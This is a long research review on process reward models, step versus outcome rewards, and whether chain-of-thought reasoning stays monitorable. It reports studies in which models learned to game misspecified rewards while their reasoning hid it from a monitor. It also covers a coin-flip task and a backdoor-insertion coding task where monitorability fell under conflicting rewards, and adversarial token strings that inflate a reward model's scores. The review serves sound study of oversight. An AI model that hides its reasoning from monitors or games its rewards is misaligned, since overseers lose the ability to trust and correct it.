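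A model can still do a lot of hidden work within this bound, since it can run vast numbers of operations in parallel at each of those 11,662 stages. The bound is also little help in identifying which everyday problems exceed the limit. The reply also depends on the model's design. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that a similar measure has grown slowly across open-weight models but would jump in designs that feed internal states back into the network without turning them into words.

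Experiments broadly support the reply. When Jia and Mu changed a number in Gemma-2-9B's reasoning, the model followed the mistake to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on multistep arithmetic problems and 3.9% on grade-school word problems. How difficult a problem is depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker on these tests, followed such mistakes more often, about 78% of the time on the arithmetic problems and 12% on the word problems. But a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 followed relatively few mistakes even on tasks where its accuracy was poor, possibly because it had learned to check its work.

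On easy problems, models can write many steps that don't affect the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read the final answer from the internal activations of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, the classifiers could identify the answer long before a monitor reading the text could. Stopping the reasoning once the classifier was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on these questions, and up to 30% on hard science questions, at similar accuracy. DeepSeek-R1's developers relied mainly on outcome rewards, so a model can produce a lot of idle text without any step rewards. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) reviewed earlier results and found that prompting models to write out their reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems.

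A policy that needs its written reasoning to reach the answer may not need the steps to be valid. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models from scratch on artificial word problems whose solutions a program can check. For one model, they scrambled the words in the first 30% of each training solution's sentences. It learned to write a scrambled block followed by normal sentences, and none of its solutions passed the check. Yet it correctly answered 75% of problems that needed fifteen operations, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without any reasoning. Some of the benefit presumably came from the intact sentences.

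A step reward would help here because a grader would reject the scrambled block. A policy that can't solve the problem without writing would then have to do its working in a form the grader accepts. It could still leave out part of the work. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that even when evidence shows that a model relies on its text, the text may not contain all the relevant computation.

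### The cost of a second computation

Another reply is that a policy with limited capacity gains nothing by working out its answer internally and also writing an unrelated derivation for the grader. It would do better to use the derivation it has to write anyway.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on solutions that belonged to different problems, so that it had to write an irrelevant derivation before every answer. With only 124 million parameters, it still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations. Its accuracy fell to 30% at eleven operations and 20% at fifteen, where always answering zero would score about 15%. Over the whole training range it solved 82% of problems, against 88% for the model that wrote no reasoning. So the model could work out answers internally while writing unrelated text when problems were short, but not when they were long. The training data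 forced the model to work this way, however, and any grader who compared the derivation with the problem would reject it.

The economy argument supports the opposite conclusion when the policy already has an answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that rederiving what the model already believes would be an inefficient use of finite computation. The written derivation is then redundant. If the model makes a mistake halfway through, it may even do better to return to its first answer than to follow the flawed steps.

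This can happen on hard problems too. Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which another small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 15–18% without written reasoning and over 90% with it. Putting the answer in the prompt still made the reasoning unnecessary. A memorized solution or a reliable hint could do the same. Having the answer in advance also makes the derivation easier for the policy to write.

For a policy in this position, the two kinds of reward do differ. An outcome reward pays nothing extra for the derivation, so a modest charge for length would encourage the policy to drop it. Step rewards, in the form Pan and colleagues give, add up over the steps:

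J = E[Σₖ Rₖ]

If acceptable steps earn positive scores, the policy gains by continuing to write them after they have stopped affecting the answer.

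## The view that the effect depends on whether the two rewards conflict

Developers can reward a policy for its steps and its answers at the same time. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, argue that whether the reasoning stays informative depends on how the two rewards relate. A policy that can describe what it is doing and still earn both rewards will probably keep describing it, but if an honest description lowers its reward, it will learn to write something else.

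They measure success by *monitorability*, which means that someone reading the chain of thought can detect a particular property of the policy's behaviour, such as an intention to cheat. A chain can be monitorable for cheating and still contain many steps that do not drive the answer.

### Three ways two rewards can be related

Kaufmann and colleagues split the total reward into two terms:

R(x, s, a) = R_out(x, a) + R_cot(x, s)

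R_out depends only on the answer a, so it is an outcome reward. R_cot depends only on the reasoning text s, and it includes step rewards from a text-only grader and penalties for long reasoning. On this view, R_cot acts on the words the policy writes, while R_out acts on the computation that produces the answer.

Two rewards are *in conflict* if the text that earns a high R_cot cannot describe the computation needed for a high R_out. Suppose a coding model gains reward when its program passes some tests and loses reward when a monitor finds a plan to cheat on them in its chain of thought. If cheating is the best way to pass, the model will always lose reward for describing its method accurately.

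Two rewards are *orthogonal* if at least one text both earns a high R_cot and describes the computation accurately. For example, a reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal because the policy can still write, in capitals, that it is going to cheat. The rewards are *aligned* if writing high-scoring text forces the policy to do computations that also improve its answers.

When two rewards are orthogonal, an honest, high-scoring text exists by definition, but training might settle on a different one. Kaufmann and colleagues address this by assuming that training starts from a model that, like current ones, reasons in human language and tends to write down the critical steps on difficult problems. They limit the framework mainly to cases where the important computation happens in the chain of thought, and they don't assume that the chain always reflects what happens inside the network.

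They also concede that a pair may be hard to classify in advance, because a developer would have to know which computation the policy will need and which descriptions of it the grader will accept.

### Coin flips and backdoors

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the framework on two tasks. In one, a model followed a sequence of coin flips and reported the final state, and a monitor checked whether the reasoning was recognizably about coins. In the other, the model put a backdoor (a hidden weakness) into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. The researchers paired each task's outcome reward with several CoT rewards and classified each pair using the definitions. They used both ordinary reinforcement learning and in-context reinforcement learning, where a model adapts to feedback in its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

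Monitorability fell sharply when the two rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimize, which may explain why some earlier attempts to make models hide their reasoning failed, since a model that strongly tends to write out its reasoning needs a lot of optimization pressure to stop.

One of the conflicting rewards on the coin task was a length penalty. The model still had to keep track of the flips, but the penalty discouraged full words, so it switched to abbreviations that a reader couldn't interpret with confidence. The model probably still relied on these steps, whereas critics of step rewards worry about readable steps that don't affect the answer.

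The results are less informative about aligned rewards. The framework predicts that these rewards improve monitorability, but Kaufmann and colleagues report only that it stayed high. This supports the claim that such rewards do no harm on these two tasks, but does not show the improvement that supporters of step rewards hope for.

### Length penalties on ordinary reasoning models

A length penalty should be harmless until it leaves too little room for an honest account. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small reasoning models on competition mathematics with three kinds of length pressure. One cut off every attempt at a fixed limit, another put a target length in the prompt, and the third favoured attempts shorter than others at the same problem.

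They then gave the models questions with a biasing cue and asked a monitor whether the cue had influenced the answer. When the cue was a user's political or personal preference, monitorability never fell by more than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the reasoning was 70% shorter. Acknowledging such an influence takes only a sentence. When the cue was a misleading remark in a medical question, monitorability fell by more than 0.2 on all three models at the shortest target length, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

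This broadly fits the prediction, but lack of room cannot fully explain the drop. One model with fairly long chains scored 0.49 on the medical questions, while another with shorter chains scored 0.83. The drop depended more on how much training had shortened a model's usual reasoning. The mathematics problems used in training contained no such cues, so the reward for brevity never conflicted with disclosing one. The models seem to have carried a general habit of leaving things out into new tasks.

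Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness, by testing how much a chain of thought helped other models predict the policy's answers to similar questions. Faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the policies had become less consistent, which the definition of conflict gives no reason to expect. Before training, Olmo3-7B based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on a patient's glucose level, and its chain of thought showed this. After training with a medium target length, the chain of thought still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but the answers no longer followed glucose reliably.

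A forum post by Luc Feron and a co-author, *side effects of length penalty in rl*, reports the opposite effect on a hint test. When models trained on mathematics with a length penalty switched answers because of a hint, their reasoning more often identified the hint as the cause. The difference remained among responses of similar length. An earlier study of some of the same models had found a decline, but it counted any mention of the hint, while Feron and the co-author counted only reasoning that relied on it.

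### An outcome reward can be enough

Yan and Hewitt (2026) found in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that monitorability can degrade even when the reward ignores the chain of thought altogether. One would expect it to survive in that case, because an honest chain of thought would not lower the policy's reward. They trained three models with outcome rewards that contradicted the stated task: exceeding a word limit, passing some but not all of a program's tests, or preferring a response from Google's Gemini over one from Anthropic's Claude that people had rated equally good.

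The models learned the rewarded behaviour in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward, but the monitor flagged only 18% of the offending attempts. On the length task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times that length.

Yan and Hewitt had another model infer a description of the faulty reward from high- and low-scoring outputs, and put that description in the prompt for half of the training attempts. The resulting policies misbehaved almost as often (79%), but now tended to state what the reward favoured, and the monitor's detection rate rose to 85%. So the original policies could have disclosed their behaviour with little loss of reward, because the two rewards were orthogonal, but training didn't lead them to do so.

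Kaufmann and colleagues could reply that these behaviours are outside their scope, because a policy doesn't need written reasoning to prefer one company's model or to write too much. That is plausible, but their scope then excludes many kinds of misbehaviour a developer would want to detect.

The effects of the two rewards are also less separate than the equation suggests, since the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes creative-writing training with a reward model that scored only the final response. During this training, the share of reasoning texts that named the internet forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

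### Correct steps on hard mathematics

Kaufmann and colleagues themselves link process supervision to the aligned category, but the three cases that follow apply their definitions to particular step rewards, which is an inference.

Suppose a policy earns one reward for solving a hard mathematics problem and another for each correct step. If the policy can't solve the problem without writing out its work, and the grader is careful, the intermediate results that earn step rewards are the ones it needs to reach the answer, so the two rewards should be aligned.

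Jia and Mu found that altered numbers mislead models far more often on hard arithmetic than on grade-school problems, which supports the premise that policies use their steps on hard problems. Adding one to a number had nearly the same effect as more than doubling it. Lucky answers also seem to be rare when a problem has many possible answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found very few correct answers with invalid reasoning on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

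A learned grader can bring the step reward into conflict with the outcome reward. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that positive step scores on wrong solutions can teach a policy to write fluent but incorrect mathematics. It proposes subtracting the average step score of the wrong solutions to the same problem, so that the scores rank those solutions against each other without rewarding them as a group.

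Other developers reward reasoning only when the answer is right. This departs from Kaufmann and colleagues' assumption that the rewards add, since a good reasoning score can't make up for a wrong answer. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) used such an outcome-gated reward on logic problems. With a pure outcome reward, performance on problems that require reasoning back to an explanation fell below its level before reinforcement learning. Giving 20% of the weight to matching reference steps restored it. An aligned pair of rewards should produce this result, although better performance doesn't establish that the policy relied on the steps.

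### Answers the policy can guess or recall

The classification is less certain when the policy has memorized the answer. The pair still counts as orthogonal, even if the policy in fact recalls the answer and writes a derivation that has no effect on it, because recall isn't strictly needed for the outcome reward. The policy could derive the answer and describe the derivation accurately, which would earn both rewards. The rewards seem to conflict when the policy does rely on recall, because an accurate account would be "I remember that it is B", and a grader who wants a derivation will reject it.

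Boppana and colleagues found signs of such idle text by cutting off DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and forcing it to answer. They compared how quickly the forced answers and a text monitor's guesses became more accurate as the reasoning went on. The average gap between the two rates was 0.505 on questions that mostly need recall and 0.010 on hard science questions. The gaps differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.334 and 0.185.

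Their other method, reading the answer from internal activations, needs more care. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) showed that such readings can pick up whichever option the model is about to mention. Just before one model named a wrong option in a synthetic puzzle, they could identify that option 96.6% of the time and the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam from which Boppana and colleagues took their recall questions, a different model showed the reverse pattern. The forced answers are safer evidence because they don't depend on reading activations.

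The deciding factor is whether this policy can answer correctly without the reasoning, and the type of question is only a rough guide to that. Among the MMLU subjects that Jia and Mu tested, corrupted reasoning misled Gemma-2-9B least often in high-school psychology (7.5%) and most often in global facts (53.7%), which is largely recall.

Guessing poses a different problem, because the policy has no reliable route to the answer. Wang and colleagues studied models that compare two responses, where a coin toss is right half the time. Human critics' main objections were missing from the critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The researchers then trained smaller models with the reward

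R = 1 + λ · R_process if the choice is right, and 0 if it is wrong

where R_process is 1 if the critique sufficiently matches a human critic's main points, and λ sets its weight. (Badly formatted outputs received −1.) This improved both the critiques and the choices compared with an outcome reward alone. To match the critic, a model has to notice the flaw that makes one response worse, and noticing it helps with the choice. A step reward can therefore bring the two rewards closer to alignment even when guessing is easy. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the choices depended on the written critiques.

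### Approved reasons when another reason predicts the answer

Now suppose a developer rewards such a judge for agreeing with a set of labels and also for giving reasons about accuracy and clarity. If the labels favour one company's model, authorship helps predict them, but a step that names the author gets no reward. The two rewards then conflict, and the framework predicts that the judge will base its verdict on authorship and write about clarity. Laboratory experiments on graded reasoning test this kind of prediction directly.

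Yan and Hewitt's judging task used the biased outcome reward but no step reward for approved reasons. Its monitorability scores were already between 0.01 and 0.04, so a step reward could hardly have lowered them. But a step reward could have undone their remedy, which raised the scores to between 0.25 and 0.52 by getting the judge to state its preference for Gemini. A grader that rewards reasons about quality would give those statements low scores.

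The judge's reasoning often ended with its preference scores, and when Yan and Hewitt gave that reasoning to an untrained model, the model copied the scores. The line with the scores determined the model's answer in that test, but it did not show why the judge had chosen them.

The two rewards conflict only if the unapproved reason predicts something that the approved reasons don't. If the judge could earn just as much by assessing quality, an honest text would again earn both rewards. The judge couldn't do this in Yan and Hewitt's task, because people had rated the two responses equally good and only authorship determined which choice earned the reward. A developer could estimate the strength of the conflict by removing the authorship cue from the prompts and measuring how much outcome reward a trained judge then loses.

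## What different step labels measure

How steps are labeled partly determines whether a step reward conflicts with the outcome reward. The critics assume a grader who judges the text of a step. Many developers instead label a step by what happens after it, so a true but pointless remark can get a very different score than that grader would give it.

Suppose a policy has to multiply 17 by 24. Starting from the question alone, it gets the right answer 60% of the time. In one attempt it writes the four correct steps below, the third of which contributes nothing to the answer. If researchers stop the policy after each step and let it finish many times from there, it succeeds 70% of the time after the first step, 95% after the second, 95% after the third and 100% after the fourth. (These numbers are invented.)

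| Step | Human label | Hard Monte Carlo | Soft Monte Carlo | Progress | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 24 = 20 + 4, so 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4. | positive | 1 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 2. 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. | positive | 1 | 0.95 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 3. Both 340 and 68 are even. | neutral | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. 340 + 68 = 408. | positive | 1 | 1.00 | +0.05 | 0 |

### Human judgments of correctness

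A human label yₜ is 1 if an annotator accepts step t, given the problem and the steps before it, and 0 otherwise. Developers train the PRM's score rₜ to match these labels by minimizing the cross-entropy:

L = −Σₜ [yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)]

The remark about even numbers would get the neutral label that Lightman and colleagues offered their annotators, which barely lowers a solution's score.

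One set of labeling instructions required an acceptable step to contain only easily verified computations, so a correct step that skipped a long calculation was labeled negative. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers subjects beyond mathematics, similarly labels a step "bad" if it takes extensive effort to check, though a correct but redundant step is "OK". Labels like these fall between plausibility and validity because they depend on what a reader can confirm quickly.

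In an early phase of the PRM800K project, annotators rated several candidates for the next step, and the solution continued from a positive one, or from a neutral one if none were positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made very slow progress. The project didn't train the policy on these ratings, so this isn't evidence of what a policy would learn from them.

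### Monte Carlo labels

Human labels are expensive. For *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues replaced them with *Monte Carlo* labels, which estimate a probability by random sampling. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To measure it, a second model, the *completer*, writes N continuations from that step:

soft label: yₜ = (number of continuations that reach the right answer) / N

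hard label: yₜ = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, and 0 otherwise

In the multiplication example, the idle remark has a soft label of 0.95 and the first step only 0.70, although the first step split the problem into easier parts. The label measures how promising the solution is after the step, and most of that promise may come from earlier steps. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish a PRM, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a *value model*, which predicts future success. They say Monte Carlo labels in effect train a value model.

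Hard labels are also more likely to mark a wrong step as correct when the completer writes more continuations. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in five, the step has a 59% chance of being labelled correct with four continuations and an 83% chance with eight (1 − 0.8⁸). In *Math-Shepherd*, hard labels agreed with human labels on 86% of 160 grade-school steps when the completer wrote four continuations, but agreement fell when it wrote more, probably for this reason.

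Agreement is much lower on harder problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K and found that they matched only 61% to 67% of the time. A larger completer didn't help. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached about 66%. Some wrong steps passed because the completer corrected them later, and some correct steps failed because the completer made a mistake afterwards.

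Xie and colleagues had another model look for continuations that explicitly corrected the step, and stopped counting those as successes. With one completer, this raised agreement from 61% to between 68% and 71%, depending on the judging model. But the method can't catch silent corrections, and Jia and Mu found that Gemma-2-9B silently corrected nearly all inserted mistakes in grade-school problems.

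Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also compared Monte Carlo labels with a language model's judgments of the same solutions. They kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, those where both methods agreed on the location of the first error, if any. The two kinds of label evidently measure different things, and PRMs trained on them differ in how well they find errors.

### Progress rewards and the choice of prover

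Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward the change in the chance of success:

A^μ(sₜ, aₜ) = Q^μ(sₜ, aₜ) − Q^μ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Here sₜ is the problem plus the text before step t, aₜ is the step itself, and Q^μ is the chance that a model μ, called the *prover*, reaches the right answer after that step. For the first step, the amount subtracted is the chance of success from the problem alone.

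If the policy in the example is its own prover, the rewards for the four steps are 0.10, 0.25, 0 and 0.05. The intermediate values cancel, so the total is the final chance of a correct answer minus the starting chance, 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40. Adding ten more remarks about even numbers would not change this total. If the prover is instead a second policy that already gets 17 × 24 right 98% of the time without writing anything, the rewards for the same text can total at most 0.02, although an annotator would label every step the same way.

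The cancellation also explains a counterexample in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. In a two-step task, the first choice leads to position b or position c. The best next move earns 1 from b and 2/3 from c, but the policy that supplies the labels earns only 0 from b and 1/2 from c. If a learner adds up the labelling policy's expected scores, the route through b totals 0 + 1 = 1 and the route through c totals 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6, so the learner chooses c, the worse route. Adding up progress instead gives the true values, 1 for b and 2/3 for c.

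Using the policy as its own prover has a drawback, however. Standard reinforcement learning already credits a step with the difference it makes to the policy's chance of success, so Setlur and colleagues show that rewarding that difference again produces the same update as the outcome reward alone. They therefore use a separate prover and weight the update for each step by

Q^π(sₜ, aₜ) + α · A^μ(sₜ, aₜ)

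where π is the policy in training and α sets the weight on progress. Each step gets credit for its own progress but not for the progress of later steps. If it also got credit for those, the prover's estimates would cancel along the solution. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) restates the general result, an older lemma that adding the change in any such quantity to the reward leaves the best policy the same.

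The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. A weak prover almost always fails and a strong one almost always succeeds, even after a step that merely restates the question, so progress is close to zero in both cases. One option is to let the policy try K times and keep a correct attempt if there is one, which raises a chance of success q to 1 − (1 − q)^K. With K = 4, an improvement from 5% to 10% becomes one from about 19% to 34%, which makes a useful step on a hard problem easier to detect. In Setlur and colleagues' search experiments with a small model, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. Their 27-billion-parameter model also did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than when it served as its own prover.

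### Where progress and causal role come apart

Progress is a closer measure of a step's causal role than correctness is, because it compares what happens after the step is added with what happened before. Du and colleagues measure a step's importance in the same way, but they track the answer the model gave, whether right or wrong. Even so, a step can drive the answer without making any progress.

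One reason is that the policy may write the missing step again. Consider a third policy that can't multiply without writing out its working, but does so reliably enough that it also succeeds 98% of the time. Its steps earn at most 0.02 in total, just like those of the policy that doesn't need them. Macar and colleagues call this tendency of content to return *resilience*. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used resampling to measure how much sentences influenced the answer in two small reasoning models, and found that sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty had more influence than sentences that did calculations. Resilience may help explain this result, since a model that loses a calculation can often redo it.

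Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring the answer's probability immediately after each step, before the policy continues. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scores steps by how much they raise the log-probability of the right answer under the policy itself, and uses those scores to assign length penalties. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) also considers how far a step shifts a model away from wrong answers. These methods take less compute because they need no continuations, but they may undervalue preparatory steps. For example, writing 24 as 20 + 4 makes the problem easier without making 408 much more likely as the policy's next output.

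The estimate may also come from the wrong model. If the second policy is the prover for the first, all four steps in the table look nearly worthless, although the first policy relied on three of them. A weaker prover could instead give a large reward for a step that the policy being trained didn't need.

A misleading step can score low on progress even though it drives the answer. Suppose the policy writes 17 × 4 = 78 in step 2 and its chance of success drops from 0.70 to 0.10. Progress is −0.60, but the step is operative because it leads to the answer 418. A developer wants a negative score here, but the low score doesn't mean that the step was idle. *Stepwise Penalization* gives zero to any step that adds no new information about the right answer, so a harmful step can score the same as an idle one. A step that replaces one wrong answer with another also makes no progress, however much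 it changes the outcome.

Macar and colleagues avoid both difficulties by comparing the whole distribution of answers:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′) ‖ p(A)]

Here p(A) is the distribution of final answers with sentence Sᵢ in place, and p(A′) is the distribution when the model writes something with a different meaning there. D_KL is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge, whether the answers get better or worse. It is therefore a better measure of influence but a poor reward on its own, since an error like 17 × 4 = 78 would score well.

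Progress is also hard to estimate. With eight continuations at each point, the measured progress of step 1 would have a standard error of about 0.24, more than twice its true value of 0.10. The idle remark would get a nonzero score almost half the time by chance. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that even ordinary Monte Carlo labels can lead a PRM to fit sampling noise, and suggests training on the number of successes out of N instead of treating the observed success rate as the true probability.

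Some developers turn progress into a yes-or-no label to avoid relying on small differences. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) labels a step positive if the ratio of the success rate after it to the rate before it reaches a threshold. With eight continuations, a threshold of 0.9 accepts steps that leave the rate unchanged, such as idle remarks, while a threshold of 1.1 accepts only steps that raise it.

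### Conditional reward models

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose a reward based on the risk of a fatal mistake. Their model estimates h(t), the probability that step t puts the solution in a *wrong state*, given that no earlier step did so. A wrong state is one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The chance of avoiding one through step t, and the reward for that step, are

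S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

rₜ = log(1 − h(t))

The rewards for a whole solution add up to the logarithm of its final S. No step can earn more than zero, and an ideal model would give zero to all four steps in the example. It therefore wouldn't reward the idle remark, but it also wouldn't distinguish it from the step that contributed most to the answer. A real model will have some uncertainty about every step, so padding would lower the total slightly.

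S(t) is better understood as the chance that nothing has yet gone irreparably wrong than as the likelihood of eventually reaching the right answer, which is how Zhang, Shan and colleagues describe it. A policy's chance of success can rise as it works, as it does in the example, but S(t) can only stay level or fall.

The definition also assumes that a solution with the right final answer never entered a wrong state. If two mistakes cancel out, training teaches the model that both steps were safe. For solutions with wrong answers, the model learns where the first wrong state occurs from labels in the *Math-Shepherd* dataset. Those labels come from sampled continuations, so they depend on which mistakes the completer could recover from.

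### Planted errors

Instead of looking for mistakes in existing solutions, a developer can create them. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start with a chain of logical inferences in which a symbolic checker, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules, has confirmed every step. They corrupt one step and recompute everything after it as if the false conclusion were true. For most types of error, the checker then confirms that the false conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps, and they discard the example if it does. Each example has the form

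(G, C⁺, C⁻, k, e)

where G is the conclusion to reach, C⁺ is the correct chain, C⁻ is the corrupted one, k is the position of the first error and e is its type. Finally, they translate both chains into ordinary language, keeping the names and background the same.

The same method would change 17 × 4 = 68 to 17 × 4 = 78 in the multiplication example and make the last line 340 + 78 = 418. The first error would then be in step 2, and the last line would be correct arithmetic using a wrong number.

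These labels measure validity more directly than the others because they don't depend on an annotator's patience or a completer's skill. The wrong answer also depends on the planted error, but only because a program built the chain that way. A policy that had written 78 might go back to 68 without saying so and answer 408. A PRM trained only on planted errors would have no examples of such repairs, although real solutions contain them. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates cover a limited range of errors and that the method best suits problems with an explicit logical form.

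They also report that Gemini 3.1 judged 94.1% of the steps in these chains correctly but found the first error in only 82.5% of the chains. They conclude that finding the first error takes more than ordinary step classification. But the gap may arise simply because finding the first error takes several correct judgments in a row. If each judgment independently has a 94.1% chance of being right, the four needed to find an error in the fourth step will all be right about 78% of the time.

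### Which labels the critics' argument hits hardest

The weak claim, that step rewards don't depend on whether a step is operative, applies to any PRM that scores the text alone, including one trained on progress labels. Setlur and colleagues' verifier, for example, predicts how much each step would help the prover from the solution's text alone. To avoid this, a developer has to measure progress on the policy in training. If the developer does this by sampling continuations, the progress reward adds nothing to the outcome reward, as noted above. Measuring the probability of the answer immediately after each step could add something, because the policy has no chance to rewrite what is missing.

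The labels differ more on the strong claim, because only some of them reward padding when step scores add up. Ten more remarks like the one about even numbers could earn 10 points from a PRM that gives every correct step a score of 1, and 9.5 points from soft Monte Carlo labels. They would earn nothing from progress or from an ideal conditional reward. (Scoring a solution by its worst step, or by the product of its step scores, also removes the incentive.)

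Monte Carlo labels from a strong completer are especially vulnerable, because the completer can still solve the problem after almost any harmless sentence. When Setlur and colleagues trained policies on a strong prover's chance of success instead of its progress, the policies learned to only rephrase the question and failed to solve it. The critics' argument is therefore strongest against these labels and against correctness scores that add up over steps, and weakest against progress measured on the policy itself.

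Progress rewards also don't reward readability, which supporters of step-level rewards wanted. Setlur and colleagues argue that step rewards shouldn't mainly measure correctness, because a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the answer. A step that raises the chance of success by 0.25 gets the same reward whether or not a person could follow it, so a developer who also wants readable reasoning has to reward that separately.

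## What process reward models detect and what policies trained on them learn

A PRM is trained to predict the labels, but it may respond to other features of the text that usually accompany a good label. Testers can look for these features by changing one thing in a finished solution and checking how the score changes. A harder test is to train a policy on the scores and examine what it writes, because training can expose weaknesses that no tester thought of.

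### Solutions graded without their questions

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, used a small open PRM, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, to score 32 solutions to each of several thousand mathematics questions. They then altered the input and measured how much each score changed. Removing the question changed the scores least, substituting a different question changed them more, and replacing the question's numbers with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K's grade-school word problems.

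They also used PRMs to choose the best of N solutions when given the right question, no question or the wrong one. The table gives average accuracy (%) on four sets of problems.

| Policy and PRM | Policy alone | Best of N | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B with a Llama-3.1-8B PRM, N = 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

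In the first row, selection added only 2.1 points, so the 0.4 points lost without the question are about a fifth of the benefit. In the second row, the loss is nearly a quarter of a much larger benefit. With the wrong question, the Llama PRM selected worse solutions than the policy would have produced on its own.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent and depend little on understanding the problem. A simpler explanation for part of this is that a solution often restates its question. For example, "17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4" shows that the problem was 17 × 24. If the question is missing, the PRM can recover it from the solution, and if the question asks for 19 × 24 instead, the PRM can detect the contradiction. Changing the numbers in the question has a large effect, which suggests that the PRM compares the question with the solution when it has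 both.

Scores also changed a lot when the researchers cut the second half of a solution or left only the final answer. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the PRM relies on the familiar shape of a complete solution. But this PRM estimates the chance of success, which may well differ between a half-finished solution and a finished one.

The word "causality" in the paper's title refers to whether a solution follows from its question, not to what drove the policy's answer. The PRM would have given the same scores if a person had written the same solutions.

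### Reworded steps and corrupted ones

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) reports similar tests on two larger PRMs. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong step, while Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B estimates the chance of success. The researchers used GPT-4o to edit solutions or their questions from ProcessBench, the test of finding first errors. A good PRM should ignore the first four changes in the table and react strongly to a wrong question, wrong numbers or an invented assumption.

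| Change to the input | Average score change, Qwen | Average score change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Steps reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Steps made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Steps made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Order changed within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Invented assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |

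Both PRMs ignored style almost completely. The Qwen PRM reacted strongly to changed numbers and invented assumptions but much less to a different question, and the Skywork PRM reacted less than the Qwen PRM to all three. (The paper's prose describes the Skywork PRM as the one that reliably penalizes a different question and the Qwen PRM as missing it, which doesn't match these averages.)

Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current PRMs detect fluency and do not verify reasoning is too strong for the Qwen PRM. Its score drops by 0.85 when only the numbers in the question change, whereas a pure fluency detector should score the unchanged solution about the same. A PRM can also be right to change its score only slightly when an edit adds an invented assumption. One edit assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, which does no harm if nothing later depends on it. The researchers also used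 an automated search to find strings of tokens that greatly raised the smallest Skywork PRM's scores for flawed solutions, but the same method had little or no success against the two larger PRMs.

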